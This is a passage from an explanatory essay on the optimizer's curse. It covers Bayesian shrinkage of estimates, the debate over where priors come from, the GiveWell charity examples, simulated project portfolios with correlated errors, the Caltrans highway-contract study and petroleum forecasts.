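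This works only if the options can be treated as draws from the same population. If half the batch are familiar projects averaging 100 and half are novel ones averaging 60, a common prior mean of 80 would make the posterior means of the familiar projects 10 too low and those of the novel ones 10 too high. The same problem arises whenever the options with the noisiest estimates are also better or worse than the rest, because the formula pulls those estimates hardest towards the common mean.

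Optimism shared across all the estimates is a bigger problem. Suppose the analysts overvalue every option by 20. With a prior mean fixed at 100 from other evidence, the posterior means rise by only 10, so the prior removes half of the bias. In the ten-option example, the posterior means rise by 17, because the inflated estimates also raise the best guess of m. If the analyst used the batch average alone as her prior mean, they would rise by the full 20. She can use a batch of estimates to identify options that stand out from the others, but she needs other evidence to detect that every estimate is too high.

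### Separating real differences from errors

Each estimate is a true value plus an error. If the estimates are conditionally unbiased, the errors are uncorrelated with the true values, so the variances add:

variance of the estimates = τ² + σ².

Suppose the estimates in a batch have a variance of 8. If τ² is 7 and σ² is 1, then α is 0.875 and an estimate 4 above the prior mean should come down by 0.5. If τ² is 1 and σ² is 7, then α is 0.125 and the same estimate should come down by 3.5. We can't tell from the estimates alone which case holds. With more options, we could estimate the total variance more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how to divide it between τ² and σ².

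The total variance, τ² + σ², is hard to estimate from a small batch. Suppose τ² and σ² are both 4, and the analyst knows σ² and has ten estimates. The variance she calculates from them will typically differ from the true total of 8 by nearly 4. In about one batch in eight it will be less than 4, and subtracting σ² will give a negative estimate of τ². A prior for τ² prevents negative estimates, but it again requires outside information.

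In an experiment, the standard error supplies σ. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) fits a hierarchical prior across many experiments. The prior variance has one part common to all of them and a factor for each experiment, so the model can shrink some results less than others. But the standard error measures only sampling error, not whether the experiment resembles the setting where someone will use the result.

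A decision analysis does not produce a standard error, so the analyst has to work out how errors in the inputs affect the estimate. If a geologist's estimates of the chance of a strike have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a strike is worth $70 million more than a dry hole, σ is $7 million from this source alone. σ differs from the spread of outcomes for a single well, which is about $34 million when the chance is 60%. That spread is due to luck and would remain even if the geologist knew the chance exactly. This method also cannot find errors in things the model leaves out.

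A company can also have two teams value the same projects. If the teams work independently, their estimates share only the true value, so the covariance between them is τ². Suppose each team's estimates have a variance of 8 and the covariance is 4. Then τ² is 4, σ² is 8 − 4 = 4, and α is 0.5. When both teams' estimates have the same variance, α is the correlation between the two sets of estimates, which is how psychologists measure the reliability of a test. Averaging the two estimates also halves the error variance to 2, so the weight on the average is 4/6, or 0.67.

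The teams must not make the same errors. Suppose both rely on the same rock survey, which overstates the value of some projects and understates that of others, and its errors account for 2 of the 4 in the covariance. Then τ² is only 2 and the correct α for one team's estimate is 0.25, but the company will still calculate 0.5. Two teams from the same office, using the same software and price forecast, may agree closely and still be wrong. If a shared error raises every estimate by the same amount, it won't affect the covariance, and the company will need outside evidence to detect it.

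Measuring the correlation precisely also takes many projects. If the true correlation is 0.5, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.25 with ten projects and still about 0.14 with thirty.

Outcomes provide a better check because they don't depend on the analysts' assumptions. If luck is unrelated to the estimates, the covariance between outcomes and estimates is τ² even when the teams share errors. A line fitted to outcomes against estimates then has slope α. Choosing projects by their estimates doesn't bias this slope, although it leaves fewer low estimates to fit the line to. However, the outcome of an oil field can take decades to learn, and few companies keep the forecasts needed for a look-back.

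Someone without a usable prior can still correct the forecast if they know how large the errors are. *Inference on winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) developed estimators that account for an option having been selected. They are median-unbiased, meaning that they are too high as often as they are too low. They correct the forecast for an option already chosen, but don't show whether a less noisy option would have been a better choice.

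### What wrong inputs cost

The inputs will be wrong to some extent, so it helps to know how much this matters. Suppose there are ten options with normal true values and errors, and τ and σ are both 2. By the formula given earlier, k × σ²/√(τ² + σ²) with k = 1.54, the average overestimate from using raw estimates is about 2.18. The next table shows what happens when the analyst has the right τ and prior mean but the wrong σ, with values measured from the prior mean.

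| σ the analyst believes | Weight she uses | Her average forecast | Average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.0 | 4.35 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.48 | 2.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 2.18 | −1.31 |

Suppose the correct weight on an estimate is 1/2. An analyst who thinks the standard deviation of the errors is half its real size keeps 60% of the overestimate, and one who thinks it is twice its real size makes forecasts that are too low by the same amount. In general, if an analyst uses a weight a when the correct weight is α, the fraction of the overestimate that remains is (a − α)/(1 − α).

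The first analyst may do even worse if she estimates τ² from the batch. She subtracts her σ² of 1 from the batch's variance of 8 and gets a τ² of 7. Her weight is then 0.875, and 75% of the overestimate remains. Because she underestimates the errors, she also overestimates how much the options differ.

But the fraction also shows that a rough correction is often better than none. Corrected estimates have a smaller average error than raw ones whenever the weight lies between 2α − 1 and 1. If α is 0.5, any weight between 0 and 1 reduces the error. If α is 0.9, a weight below 0.8 makes the forecasts worse than the raw estimates. The analyst therefore has plenty of room for error when the estimates are noisy. She has little when they are accurate, but then they need little correction.

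A mistake in the prior mean shifts every posterior mean by 1 − α times the size of the mistake. If the prior mean is wrong by 2, every posterior mean is wrong by 1. The prior mean would have to be wrong by 4.35, more than two standard deviations of the true values, before the average error matched that of the raw estimates.

None of these mistakes changes the ranking, since all ten options have the same prior and the same σ. When σ differs between options, a wrong input can lead to a wrong choice. In the earlier comparison, project A had an estimate of 180 and a σ of 60, and project B had an estimate of 150 and a σ of 15. With a prior mean of 100 and a τ of 30, their posterior means were 116 and 140. If the analyst believed that A's σ was 30, she would calculate a posterior mean of 140 for A as well. If she believed it was any lower, she would choose A and lose 24 on average.

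The analyst can find these break-even points before she decides. With the other inputs as given, B ranks first as long as τ is below about 73. If τ is 30, B ranks first as long as the prior mean is below 140, so two executives who disagree about whether such projects average 80 or 120 can both choose B without settling their disagreement.

### The charge that nobody has the inputs

Christian Smith argues in his essay that the Bayesian correction often assumes knowledge that nobody has. He had spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He accepts that the correction may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past data on both its estimates and the measured results. His criticism is aimed at effective altruists, who try to find the causes where money does the most good. He says that the impact of most charitable programs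 has never been rigorously measured, and that many of the causes effective altruists consider are new.

In such cases, he calls the correction a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that requires something people usually don't have and turns out to be more troublesome than the original problem. Here, the missing requirement is a well-grounded prior.

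Coverage Critic also doesn't think a guess can fill the gap. Probabilities are useful for a coin toss between friends, because people have seen many coin tosses. But if you asked several atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, he expects some would say 10%, others 1% and others 0.001%. These are all low, but they would lead to very different decisions in a calculation with large stakes. His own estimates for whole-brain emulation, the copying of a mind onto a computer, vary too. He first puts the chance of it happening in his lifetime at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

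He thinks that treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve this. It works if a friend is in a coffee shop one block away and you have forgotten in which direction. It works badly for a vitamin program that gives three times the dose researchers have tested. In that case, it would be better to consult vitamin experts than to assume that a higher and a lower response are equally likely.

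The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2019 and drew 61 comments, according to the forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse*. The most persistent critic there argued that the curse had already been solved mathematically. People might disagree about the inputs, he argued, but that doesn't mean the correction has failed. He said that someone unsure which of several priors to use should average over them, and that the result might be too high or too low, with no reason to expect one more than the other. He also thought that attacking a prior is as hard as defending it.

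This is true of the theorem but overstated for practice. An analyst whose prior is far too wide still faces almost all of the disappointment, as the puzzle of the nearly flat prior showed. So Smith is right that merely adopting a prior doesn't remove the curse.

It doesn't follow that she should leave the estimates alone. Ranking options by their raw estimates gives each estimate a weight of 1, which assumes that the errors are negligible or that the true values are spread almost without limit. For the speculative causes that worry Smith, this is about the least believable assumption she could make. A weight of 1 also needs as much evidence as any other weight. And by the arithmetic above, these are the cases where a rough correction can be furthest off and still be better than none.

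Smith would probably not object to that. In the discussion he said there was nothing crazy about holding a sceptical prior and declining to take an estimate at face value. He objected to explicit calculation when the numbers are hazy. He pointed to venture capitalists, who fund very uncertain companies and, in his impression, seldom do Bayesian calculations despite having a lot of money at stake. The critic, who had interned at a small venture firm, replied that it used many numerical estimates and that he had never heard anyone there mention the curse. Neither man had evidence on whether such investors would do better with the correction.

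Smith suggests using several models, learning more about the subject, and funding work with quick, measurable results so that people can find out how good their models are. The critic objected that a group valuing randomly chosen projects would want to do all of these things too, even though it would face no curse. That's a fair objection to the advice as a remedy for selection, but the last suggestion is more useful than the objection implies, because an evaluator needs measured results to estimate τ and σ.

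Another commenter proposed checking whether the same option comes first under most plausible priors. The break-even points for projects A and B are a check of this kind. Smith's objection affects only the forecast if every plausible prior leads to the same choice, but it also affects the choice if plausible priors lead to different ones, as with probabilities that run from 10% to 0.001%. A decision maker can still average over the priors, but her choice then depends on the weights she gives them, and she has no records to base those weights on.

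### Charity evaluation

A later essay on choosing between charities, which prompted the Columbia blogger to write *The optimizer's curse*, applies the correction to 30 invented charities before discussing whether a real evaluator could use it. The charities' true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 for the 15 well-tested charities and 200 for the 15 speculative ones.

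By the formulas above, the highest estimate among the speculative charities averages about 390 lives, but the charity with that estimate saves about 78 on average. The highest estimate among the well-tested charities averages about 194, and that charity saves about 155. An evaluator who follows the raw estimates will usually pick a speculative charity and save about half as many lives as she could have. The shrinkage weight is 0.8 for well-tested charities and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs four times the estimate of a well-tested one to rank equally.

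In this example the evaluator knows all the inputs. The essay's author concedes that a real evaluator doesn't know the spread of true effects, the spread of the errors or how much different charities' errors are shared, and that a badly chosen correction could make matters worse. He also raises the shape of the distributions as a concern. The formula for normal distributions shrinks every estimate by the same fraction, however extreme it is. This cuts the highest estimates too much if a few charities really are many times better than the rest, and too little if analysts occasionally make enormous mistakes.

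Further scrutiny also changes the inputs. Evaluators usually look harder at whatever comes first in an initial ranking, and this removes some of the errors that put it there. The correction should then use the error variance of the reviewed estimate, which is smaller. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse and says that its scrutiny already reduces the problem, which is plausible. But scrutiny doesn't remove the differences in noise between charities, and those differences can put the wrong charity first.

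GiveWell does discount some weak evidence. Its case for treating children for parasitic worms depends on follow-ups to a single study, which found large gains in income years later. Coverage Critic lists reasons for doubt: worm infections were much heavier in the study than they usually are today, the randomization was unconventional, and no measured improvement in health easily explains the gain in income. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13. The later essay warns against adding a correction for the curse, because this factor already allows for a lucky result.

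He is less happy that GiveWell seems to assess each program in isolation, without allowing for the fact that it then selects among them. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because the Bayesian formula for independent options doesn't depend on the number of other options either. GiveWell does need to discount every program according to the quality of its evidence.

GiveWell's discounts would be easier to assess if it stated them in terms of m, τ and σ. With a prior mean of zero, a factor of 0.13 implies that the errors in such estimates have a standard deviation about 2.6 times that of the true effects. A critic can dispute that ratio and ask what ratio GiveWell would use for malaria nets.

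## Simulated project portfolios and correlated errors

Organisations that fund projects usually choose many at once. A research council may have money for ten proposals out of forty, and a highway agency for several hundred repairs a year. Operations researchers have studied the optimizer's curse in such choices mostly by simulation. A computer draws a true value for every project from a known prior, adds a random error to get an estimate, and funds the projects with the highest estimates until the budget runs out. After many thousands of rounds, the researcher can measure how far the funded projects fell short of their estimates and how much of that shortfall the Bayesian correction would have removed. Because the researcher chooses m, τ and σ, a simulation can test how well the correction works when these values are known, but not whether an organisation could supply them.

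### Ten projects out of forty

Kettunen and Salo consider a case with 40 proposals and a budget for ten. The true values have a prior mean of 10 and a τ of 2, and the estimates have independent errors with a σ of 2. In the round they report, the ten highest estimates range from 11.6 to 13.9 and total 125. The shrinkage weight is 0.5, so their posterior means total 100 + 0.5 × 25, or 112.5. All 40 proposals have the same prior and the same σ, so the correction lowers the forecast without changing which projects are funded.

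They focus mainly on the bad case, which they measure by the 5th percentile. The portfolio's value should fall below this level only one time in twenty. An organisation may set aside a cash reserve based on this figure. On a bell curve, it lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

| | Raw estimates | Posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 125 | 112.5 |
| Variance per project | 4 | 2 |
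| Standard deviation of the total | √40 = 6.3 | √20 = 4.5 |
| 5th percentile | 115 | 105 |

A manager who relies on the raw estimates thinks she has a 5% chance of ending up below 115, but the chance is about 70% based on the corrected figures.

The correction lowers the expected total, but it also narrows the spread around it, because the prior adds information. If the selection is mild, the narrower spread can raise the 5th percentile even though the expected total falls. Kettunen and Salo simulated a choice of two small projects out of three, with a prior mean of 5 and a τ and σ of 1. On average, the correction cut the expected total by 0.60 but raised the 5th percentile by 0.08. With ten proposals instead of three, it cut the expected total by 1.80 and the 5th percentile by 1.12. In these simulations, raw estimates always overstate the portfolio's expected value, but they can either understate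 or overstate its risk.

The total of 125 in that round was lower than usual. Over many rounds with the same inputs, the ten highest estimates would add up to about 135 on average, and the projects would be worth about 118. Even 40 proposals are too few to estimate reliably how much the projects' true values differ. The 40 printed estimates have a variance of about 5, although τ² + σ² is 8, so a company that knew σ but estimated τ² from this batch would get a τ² of about 1. Its shrinkage weight would then be 0.2, and it would forecast about 105 instead of 112.5.

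Risk limits create another selection effect. Suppose an organisation funds a portfolio only if its estimated 5th percentile meets a minimum. Kettunen and Salo prove that, for projects of one type, raising this minimum increases the estimated 5th percentile of the portfolios that pass by more than it increases the real one. The stricter rule therefore reduces risk by less than the manager believes. This happens because the portfolios that pass have the highest estimates, which contain the largest errors on average.

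The paper also includes a drug portfolio example, built from published data rather than from a company's use of the method. The firm can fund three of twelve drugs, and the prior has a mean of 72 and a τ of 65. The three highest estimates total 522, with a 5th percentile of −509. After the correction, the estimated total for the same three drugs falls to 225, and the 5th percentile rises to +44. If the firm requires a 5th percentile of at least 50, it can fund only three small, safe projects worth 65 in total under the raw estimates, but a portfolio worth about 200 under the corrected ones.

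This example depends on what σ means. The antibiotic with the highest estimate, 222, has a σ of 432, and the six noisiest drugs all have a σ of at least 130. Errors that large would spread these six estimates over many hundreds, but they all lie between 79 and 222, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The published figures may describe how much a drug's earnings could vary, rather than the error in its estimated value. In that case, the estimates should be given more weight, and much of the risk that the correction removed should be restored.

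### Better forecasts and better choices

Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, show that Bayesian modelling closes the gap between forecast and result. It also raises the expected value of the funded portfolio and the expected number of funded projects that belong to the best possible portfolio. They propose a new score for each project, the probability that it belongs to that portfolio.

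The choices improve only if the correction changes the ranking, as it did for projects A and B. Suppose a funder has a large pool of proposals with a prior mean of 10 and a τ of 2. Half of the estimates have a σ of 1 and the other half a σ of 4, and the funder can afford a quarter of the proposals. For every ten projects it funds, the normal formulas give:

| Ranking by | Noisy projects among the ten | Forecast total | True total |
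|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 6.4 | 144 | 116 |
| Posterior means | 3.6 | 117.5 | 117.5 |

Ten projects picked at random would be worth 100, and ten picked with perfect knowledge would be worth about 125. The correction raises the value of the chosen projects only slightly, by just under 2, but it removes an overestimate of 28 from the forecast. The gain in value would be larger if the estimates differed more in accuracy.

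Some funders care less about the average than about finding the rare project that changes a field. Vilkkumaa's (2014) *Lectio Praecursoria*, the lecture that opened her thesis defence, gives the example of Mario Capecchi. Hardly anyone in the early 1980s believed in his project to target genes in mammalian cells, but it led to a Nobel Prize in 2007. The Bayesian correction would have given such an uncertain project a mediocre estimate at best.

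But a posterior mean doesn't show how uncertain a project's value is. With the inputs above, a well-studied project with a posterior mean of 11.5 has about a 0.3% chance of being worth more than 14, while a poorly studied one with a posterior mean of 11 has about a 5% chance. A funder looking for projects worth more than 14 should prefer the second, even though it is worth less on average.

Vilkkumaa proposes starting many projects, watching how they perform and stopping most of them. Her dissertation, *Model-based decision processes for agenda building and project funding* (2014), treats the average value of the portfolio and the number of exceptional projects as separate goals. The policy that finds the most exceptional projects can be wasteful in the short term, because much of the money goes to projects the funder later abandons.

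### Which proposals to evaluate again

A funder can also spend money on better estimates before it chooses. Vilkkumaa and colleagues worked out which projects it should re-evaluate, and her lecture gives the rule of thumb that these are the ones with particularly uncertain estimates near the selection threshold. In her illustration, the funder would currently choose projects A to D out of ten. If a second study of project E showed that it was better than D, swapping the two would bring an expected gain of €400,000.

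The value of a second study follows from the chance that it changes the decision. Let d be the distance between a project's posterior mean and the point where the decision would change, and let s be the standard deviation of the amount by which the second study would move that posterior mean. For normal distributions,

expected gain = s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = d/s,

φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the probability below z. In the case of 40 proposals, each project has a posterior variance of 2 after the first study. A second study with the same σ of 2 gives s² = 2²/(2 + 4), so s is 0.82.

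| Rank of the proposal | First estimate | Posterior mean | d | Expected gain from a second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 11.95 | 1.15 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 11.6 | 10.80 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 10.25 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 7.75 | 3.05 | 0.00 |

If the units are millions of dollars, the funder should pay up to $330,000 to re-evaluate the eleventh proposal, which just missed the cut, but only about $30,000 to re-evaluate the favourite. Re-evaluating the favourites improves their forecasts but seldom changes which proposals are funded.

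The second study has to be able to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the eleventh proposal has the same posterior mean, but its first estimate had a σ of 4. A second study with a σ of 2 is worth 0.48, while one as noisy as the first is worth only 0.29, less than a second study of the ordinary proposal in the table.

Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck, in *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, simulated a research funder that chooses 20 proposals out of 100. In one procedure, every proposal gets the same number of expert reviews. In the other, the funder discards half of the proposals after one review and buys more reviews for the rest. If each remaining proposal gets three reviews in total, the second procedure needs 200 reviews, instead of the 300 needed to review all 100 proposals three times. At their price of €500 a review, this saves €50,000.

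By their figures, reviewing also costs little compared with writing the proposals. If a project costs €100,000 and its proposal costs 5% of that to prepare, 100 applicants spend €500,000 competing for €2 million. More reviews bring the funded portfolio closer to the best possible one, but according to the slides, fairness to individual applicants is hard to guarantee. Proposals near the cut-off have almost the same value, so swapping two of them barely changes the portfolio's total value but decides which applicant gets a grant.

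### When projects share their errors

So far each project's error has been independent of the others. Errors that come from a shared source, such as one price forecast, generally make the disappointment smaller. To find out by how much, Kettunen and Salo varied the correlation between the errors in a choice of one project out of four, again with a prior mean of 10 and a τ and σ of 2. They varied the correlation between the true values too. Their results give the average amount by which the correction lowers the chosen project's estimate:

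| Correlation between true values | Errors: 0 | Errors: 0.25 | Errors: 0.5 | Errors: 0.75 | Errors: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 0.00 |

To see why, split each error into a part that all four projects share and a part specific to each project. If the correlation between errors is r, the shared part has variance rσ² and the specific part has variance (1 − r)σ². The shared part raises or lowers all four estimates by the same amount, so it can't affect which one is highest. Only the specific parts can put the wrong project first, and their variance shrinks as r rises.

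The true values split in the same way. If their correlation is q, the real differences between projects come from a part with variance (1 − q)τ². As q rises, the projects become more alike and errors decide more of the choice. When q is 1, all four projects are worth the same, and the correction reaches 2.06, the figure for four equal options with a σ of 2. A single formula reproduces the whole table to within rounding:

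average correction = k × (1 − r)σ²/√((1 − q)τ² + (1 − r)σ²),

where k is 1.03 for four options. The formula fails only when r and q are both 1. The four estimates are then identical, and the correction is zero.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, describe both effects in the same way and credit the finding to Smith and Winkler. In their slides, Salo and colleagues attribute to Smith and Winkler the claim that positively correlated errors aggravate the curse. Positively correlated true values do aggravate it, but positively correlated errors reduce it.

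The table also assumes that every pair of projects is equally correlated, but an error shared by only some of the projects can still affect which one the company chooses. Suppose four projects are truly worth the same, two depend on one price forecast and two on another, and each forecast causes an error with a standard deviation of 2. The company will choose from the pair with the more optimistic forecast and overestimate its project by 1.13 on average. If all four had used one forecast, the average overestimate would have been zero.

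An error that all the projects share doesn't change their ranking, but it can still lead a company to fund projects when it should fund none. The zeros in the table are averages over rounds in which the decision maker always funds something, so positive and negative shared errors cancel. If she could earn 12 elsewhere and funds the best project only when its estimate exceeds 12, the errors no longer cancel, because she invests more often when the shared error is positive. With fully shared errors and independent true values, she overestimates the projects she funds by about 1.3 on average.

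Bayes' rule can detect part of a shared error if the prior mean is reliable. For example, estimates of 17, 15, 14 and 14 average 15, and if the prior mean is 10, four independent projects are unlikely to all be that good. If the estimates share one error, its expected value is 4, and the posterior means are 13, 11, 10 and 10. The differences between the projects stay the same because the shared error affects every estimate equally. If the errors were independent, the posterior means would be 13.5, 12.5, 12 and 12. In either case, a company that could earn 14 elsewhere should fund none of these projects, although every raw estimate is at least 14.

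### Where the covariances could come from

To apply the matrix version of the correction, an analyst needs two covariances for every pair of projects, one for the errors and one for the true values. Forty proposals have 780 pairs, so she needs 1,560 covariances. Kettunen and Salo suggest taking them from past selections or from experts, but no expert can carefully estimate covariances for that many pairs.

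Asking about shared assumptions is an easier way to estimate the correlations between projects' errors. Suppose a forecast of the oil price has an error with a standard deviation of $5 a barrel. If one project gains $2 million in value for each extra dollar and another gains $3 million, the forecast gives their errors a covariance of 2 × 3 × 25, or 150. If each project also has an independent error with a standard deviation of $10 million, their error variances are 200 and 325, and the correlation is 0.59. The analyst can add other shared assumptions in the same way, and a few dozen answers will fill the whole matrix, though it will leave out the effect of any assumption that nobody thought to list.

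A company can use its past selections to check whether its estimation errors are correlated. If it funds ten projects a year and their errors are independent with a variance of 4, the average error for a year has a variance of 0.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of that average is 2.2. Ten years of records would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart, though not to measure the correlation closely. Outcomes also depend on luck, and an unforeseeable recession would look just like a shared error in that year's estimates.

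Vilkkumaa and Liesiö point out that a company can't estimate these covariances if it selects only one option each time, because it never sees two outcomes from the same decision. They suggest trying the methods on stocks, since an investor can later look up the value of the shares she didn't buy.

### Decision trees

A company may also face many small choices inside one plan. Erwann Rogard, Andrew Gelman and Hao Lu studied this problem in "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" (2007). In the tree that Gelman reproduces in *The optimizer's curse*, chance first determines which of several situations arises, and the decision maker then picks one of two options with uncertain payoffs. The tree's value is the payoff from the better option, averaged over all the situations.

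If the analyst estimates every payoff from a limited sample and takes the higher of each pair, she will value the tree too highly. Averaging over many situations doesn't help, because the error is upward on average in each one. If the two options are always equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, a tree with a thousand situations will still be overvalued by about 0.56.

Rogard, Gelman and Lu compared two remedies, the parametric bootstrap and hierarchical Bayes, in a simulation study. In a parametric bootstrap, the analyst fits a model to the estimates, generates artificial data from the model and repeats the analysis on those data. The fitted model gives the true answer for the artificial data, so the analyst can measure how far the repeated analysis overshoots and subtract that amount from the original result. Hierarchical Bayes works like Smith and Winkler's hierarchical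 prior.

In its simplest form, the bootstrap treats the raw estimates as the true payoffs. These estimates differ by more than the true payoffs do, so the simulated choices look easier than the real ones were. When two options are equally good, this version removes only about two fifths of the bias on average. Hierarchical Bayes is designed to avoid this problem by accounting for the errors when estimating how much the payoffs differ.

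Looking back in 2026, Gelman thinks Smith and Winkler wrote the better paper because they made a much better case that the problem matters. The two teams worked independently, and he says each paper had plenty of material that the other lacked. He sees choosing among many options and repeatedly choosing between two options over a long series as cases of one general principle.

### Evidence from highway contracts

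Vilkkumaa and Liesiö went beyond simulation and applied the theory to real selections, using 5,610 contracts that the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. Caltrans engineers estimate how much asphalt, concrete and other items a job needs, contractors bid a price for each item, and the lowest total usually wins. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of 11%.

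Vilkkumaa and Liesiö treat each bid as an estimate of what the job would cost with that contractor, and ask how much of the $2.77 billion overrun came from bias and how much from picking the lowest bid. Nobody knows what the losing contractors' work would have cost, so they use a method called expectation maximization. It starts from a guess at the priors and error variances, uses them to fill in the missing costs, re-estimates them from the completed data, and repeats until they settle.

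The method was first tested on simulated decisions in which bias caused 44% of the disappointment. It estimated the share at 49%, while an ordinary regression on the selected options alone estimated it at 100%. An organisation that keeps no record of the options it rejected may therefore blame its estimators for disappointment caused by selection.

The Caltrans analysis measured the bias and the size of the errors using 131 contracts with a single bidder, because these involved no selection. The method then attributed 24% of the overrun to bias and 67% to selection, and left 9% unexplained. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0 to 45% for bias and from 49 to 82% for selection.

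The selection share is probably too high, because the model assumes that the bidders' errors are independent. If the engineers underestimated the asphalt, the cost would have risen whichever contractor won. As in the choice among four projects, such a shared error can't make one bid look better than another. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö list the independence assumption among the limitations of their model.

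They also tested a correction that Caltrans could have made when it opened the bids, using the engineers' cost estimate as the prior mean. If the bids for a job have a spread of 20%, the errors are about 13% under the model, which gives the bid a weight of 0.6. A bid of $8 million on a job that the engineers estimated at $10 million then becomes a forecast of about $8.9 million. Such forecasts would have reduced the total overrun from $2.77 billion to $0.63 billion.

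This result is encouraging because the prior came from a document the agency already produces for every job. But Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the bias and the error variance from the same contracts they then corrected, so the improvement might be smaller on new contracts. The result also does not confirm how much of the overrun was due to selection, since moving low bids up towards a higher figure would reduce an overrun from any cause.

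### Published models and actual use

Caltrans supplied the records but did not use the correction. We can look for users in portfolio decision analysis, the branch of operations research that builds mathematical models for choosing sets of projects. In *Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Liesiö, Salo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 148 articles published in the field's journals from 2006 to 2019. Almost two thirds used a real application or real data, and half of those involved actual decision makers.

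The review does not discuss the optimizer's curse, although two of its four authors have written about it elsewhere. Its one sentence on the 2014 paper by Vilkkumaa and colleagues describes a way to find the projects for which better estimates would add the most value. So the correction was not a standard topic fifteen years after Smith and Winkler published it, even in the field that has done most to extend it to portfolios.

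Much of the work comes from Aalto University in Finland, where Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo have all worked. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also advised Tran's master's thesis there, *Bayesian-adjusted Estimates in Project Selection*, which compares Bayesian and non-Bayesian decision makers using evidence from the pharmaceutical industry. In a 2021 talk to practitioners, *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, Summers, who heads a consultancy, offered an explanation of why companies persistently overvalue their portfolios of new products, along with a remedy. The talk does not show whether clients had adopted the remedy.

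None of these works names an organisation that routinely corrects its project estimates this way, and none reports a survey of how many do. Some companies may use the correction without publishing it, since portfolio data are usually confidential. The 2021 review also criticises the field for having few systematic studies of what makes its methods succeed in organisations.

The articles in the review suggest two practical obstacles. About three quarters of them represented uncertainty formally, but only half of those used probabilities, so most of the published models contain no error variance to put into the formula. And 82% of the articles that involved actual decision makers scored projects on several criteria rather than on money alone. A company can compare forecast profit with actual profit, but it may never have a figure to compare with a project's score of 4 out of 5 for innovativeness.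 Without such figures, the company can't use a look-back to measure its errors.

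## Use in petroleum companies and the record of their forecasts

Oil companies ought to find the correction easier to use than most organisations. They value projects in money, many already work with probabilities, and they can eventually compare a field's output with its forecast. Their analysts also took an early interest in the optimizer's curse, and by 2009 the Society of Petroleum Engineers had published three papers on it.

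### The first petroleum papers

John Schuyler and Tim Nieman wrote "Optimizer's Curse: Removing the Effect of This Bias in Portfolio Planning" (2008). Nieman was the consultant who had noticed the wrong figures in Smith and Winkler's table. As the title indicates, the paper is about a company planning a whole portfolio rather than choosing a single project.

Chen and Dyer followed in 2009 with "Inevitable Disappointment in Projects Selected on the Basis of Forecasts". A University of Texas dissertation with a similar title, *Inevitable disappointment and decision making based on forecasts*, considers a company that accepts every project whose forecast exceeds a threshold. Oil companies often work this way, since they can develop several fields at once. The dissertation's solution is to update each forecast by Bayes' rule before comparing it with the threshold.

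The prospects used earlier have a prior mean of $100 million and a τ and σ of $30 million each. If a company wants only those worth at least $120 million, it should require a raw estimate of at least $140 million, which gives a posterior mean of $120 million. A company that compares raw estimates with its threshold will accept prospects estimated at $130 million, which are worth $115 million on average. The correction can also make a company less cautious. If the threshold were $80 million, the company should accept any prospect estimated above $60 million, because even one estimated at $70 million is worth $85 million on average.

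The dissertation also covers projects with several forecasts. A company can combine them into a weighted average and then shrink it, provided that the average keeps all their information about the true value. Suppose the company's own team values a prospect at $160 million with a σ of $30 million, and a consultant values it at $130 million with a σ of $60 million. If their errors are independent, the right weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a weighted average of $154 million and a posterior mean of $130 million. A simple average would give a posterior mean of $120 million, because it weights the poorer forecast as heavily as the better one.

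Begg and Bratvold, also writing in 2008, doubted that the curse was a large problem. According to Alarfaj (2018), in *Measuring and Improving the Reliability of Probabilistic Assessments in Petroleum Engineering*, they found that its average effect on a portfolio may be smaller than people had thought, especially compared with other sources of bias.

Whether they are right depends a good deal on how selective a company is. With the same prospects, the normal formulas give:

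| Share of candidates accepted | Average estimate ($ million) | Average true value ($ million) | Shortfall as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108 | 104 | 4% |
| 80% | 115 | 107 | 6% |
| 50% | 134 | 117 | 13% |
| 25% | 154 | 127 | 18% |
| 10% | 174 | 137 | 21% |

Selection introduces little bias when a company accepts nearly every project. The consultancy Independent Project Analysis (IPA) thinks that oil companies turn down too few projects early on. According to IPA's *The Portfolio Management Problem for E&P Companies*, they rarely drop a project before the stage where they choose how to develop it, and many projects then stall there. Selection may therefore be weak at first and much stronger later. IPA also observes that the industry's biggest failures all combined a very attractive resource with difficult surroundings. Project A, with its high estimate and large σ,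 would be a failure of this kind.

### What Norwegian fields produced

Companies seldom publish their forecasts, so outsiders can rarely compare them with results. In Norway, however, the petroleum directorate collects low, mean and high production forecasts for every offshore field each year, and it has let researchers use them on condition that they name no field or company. Production should have a 10% chance of falling below the low forecast (P10) and a 10% chance of exceeding the high forecast (P90).

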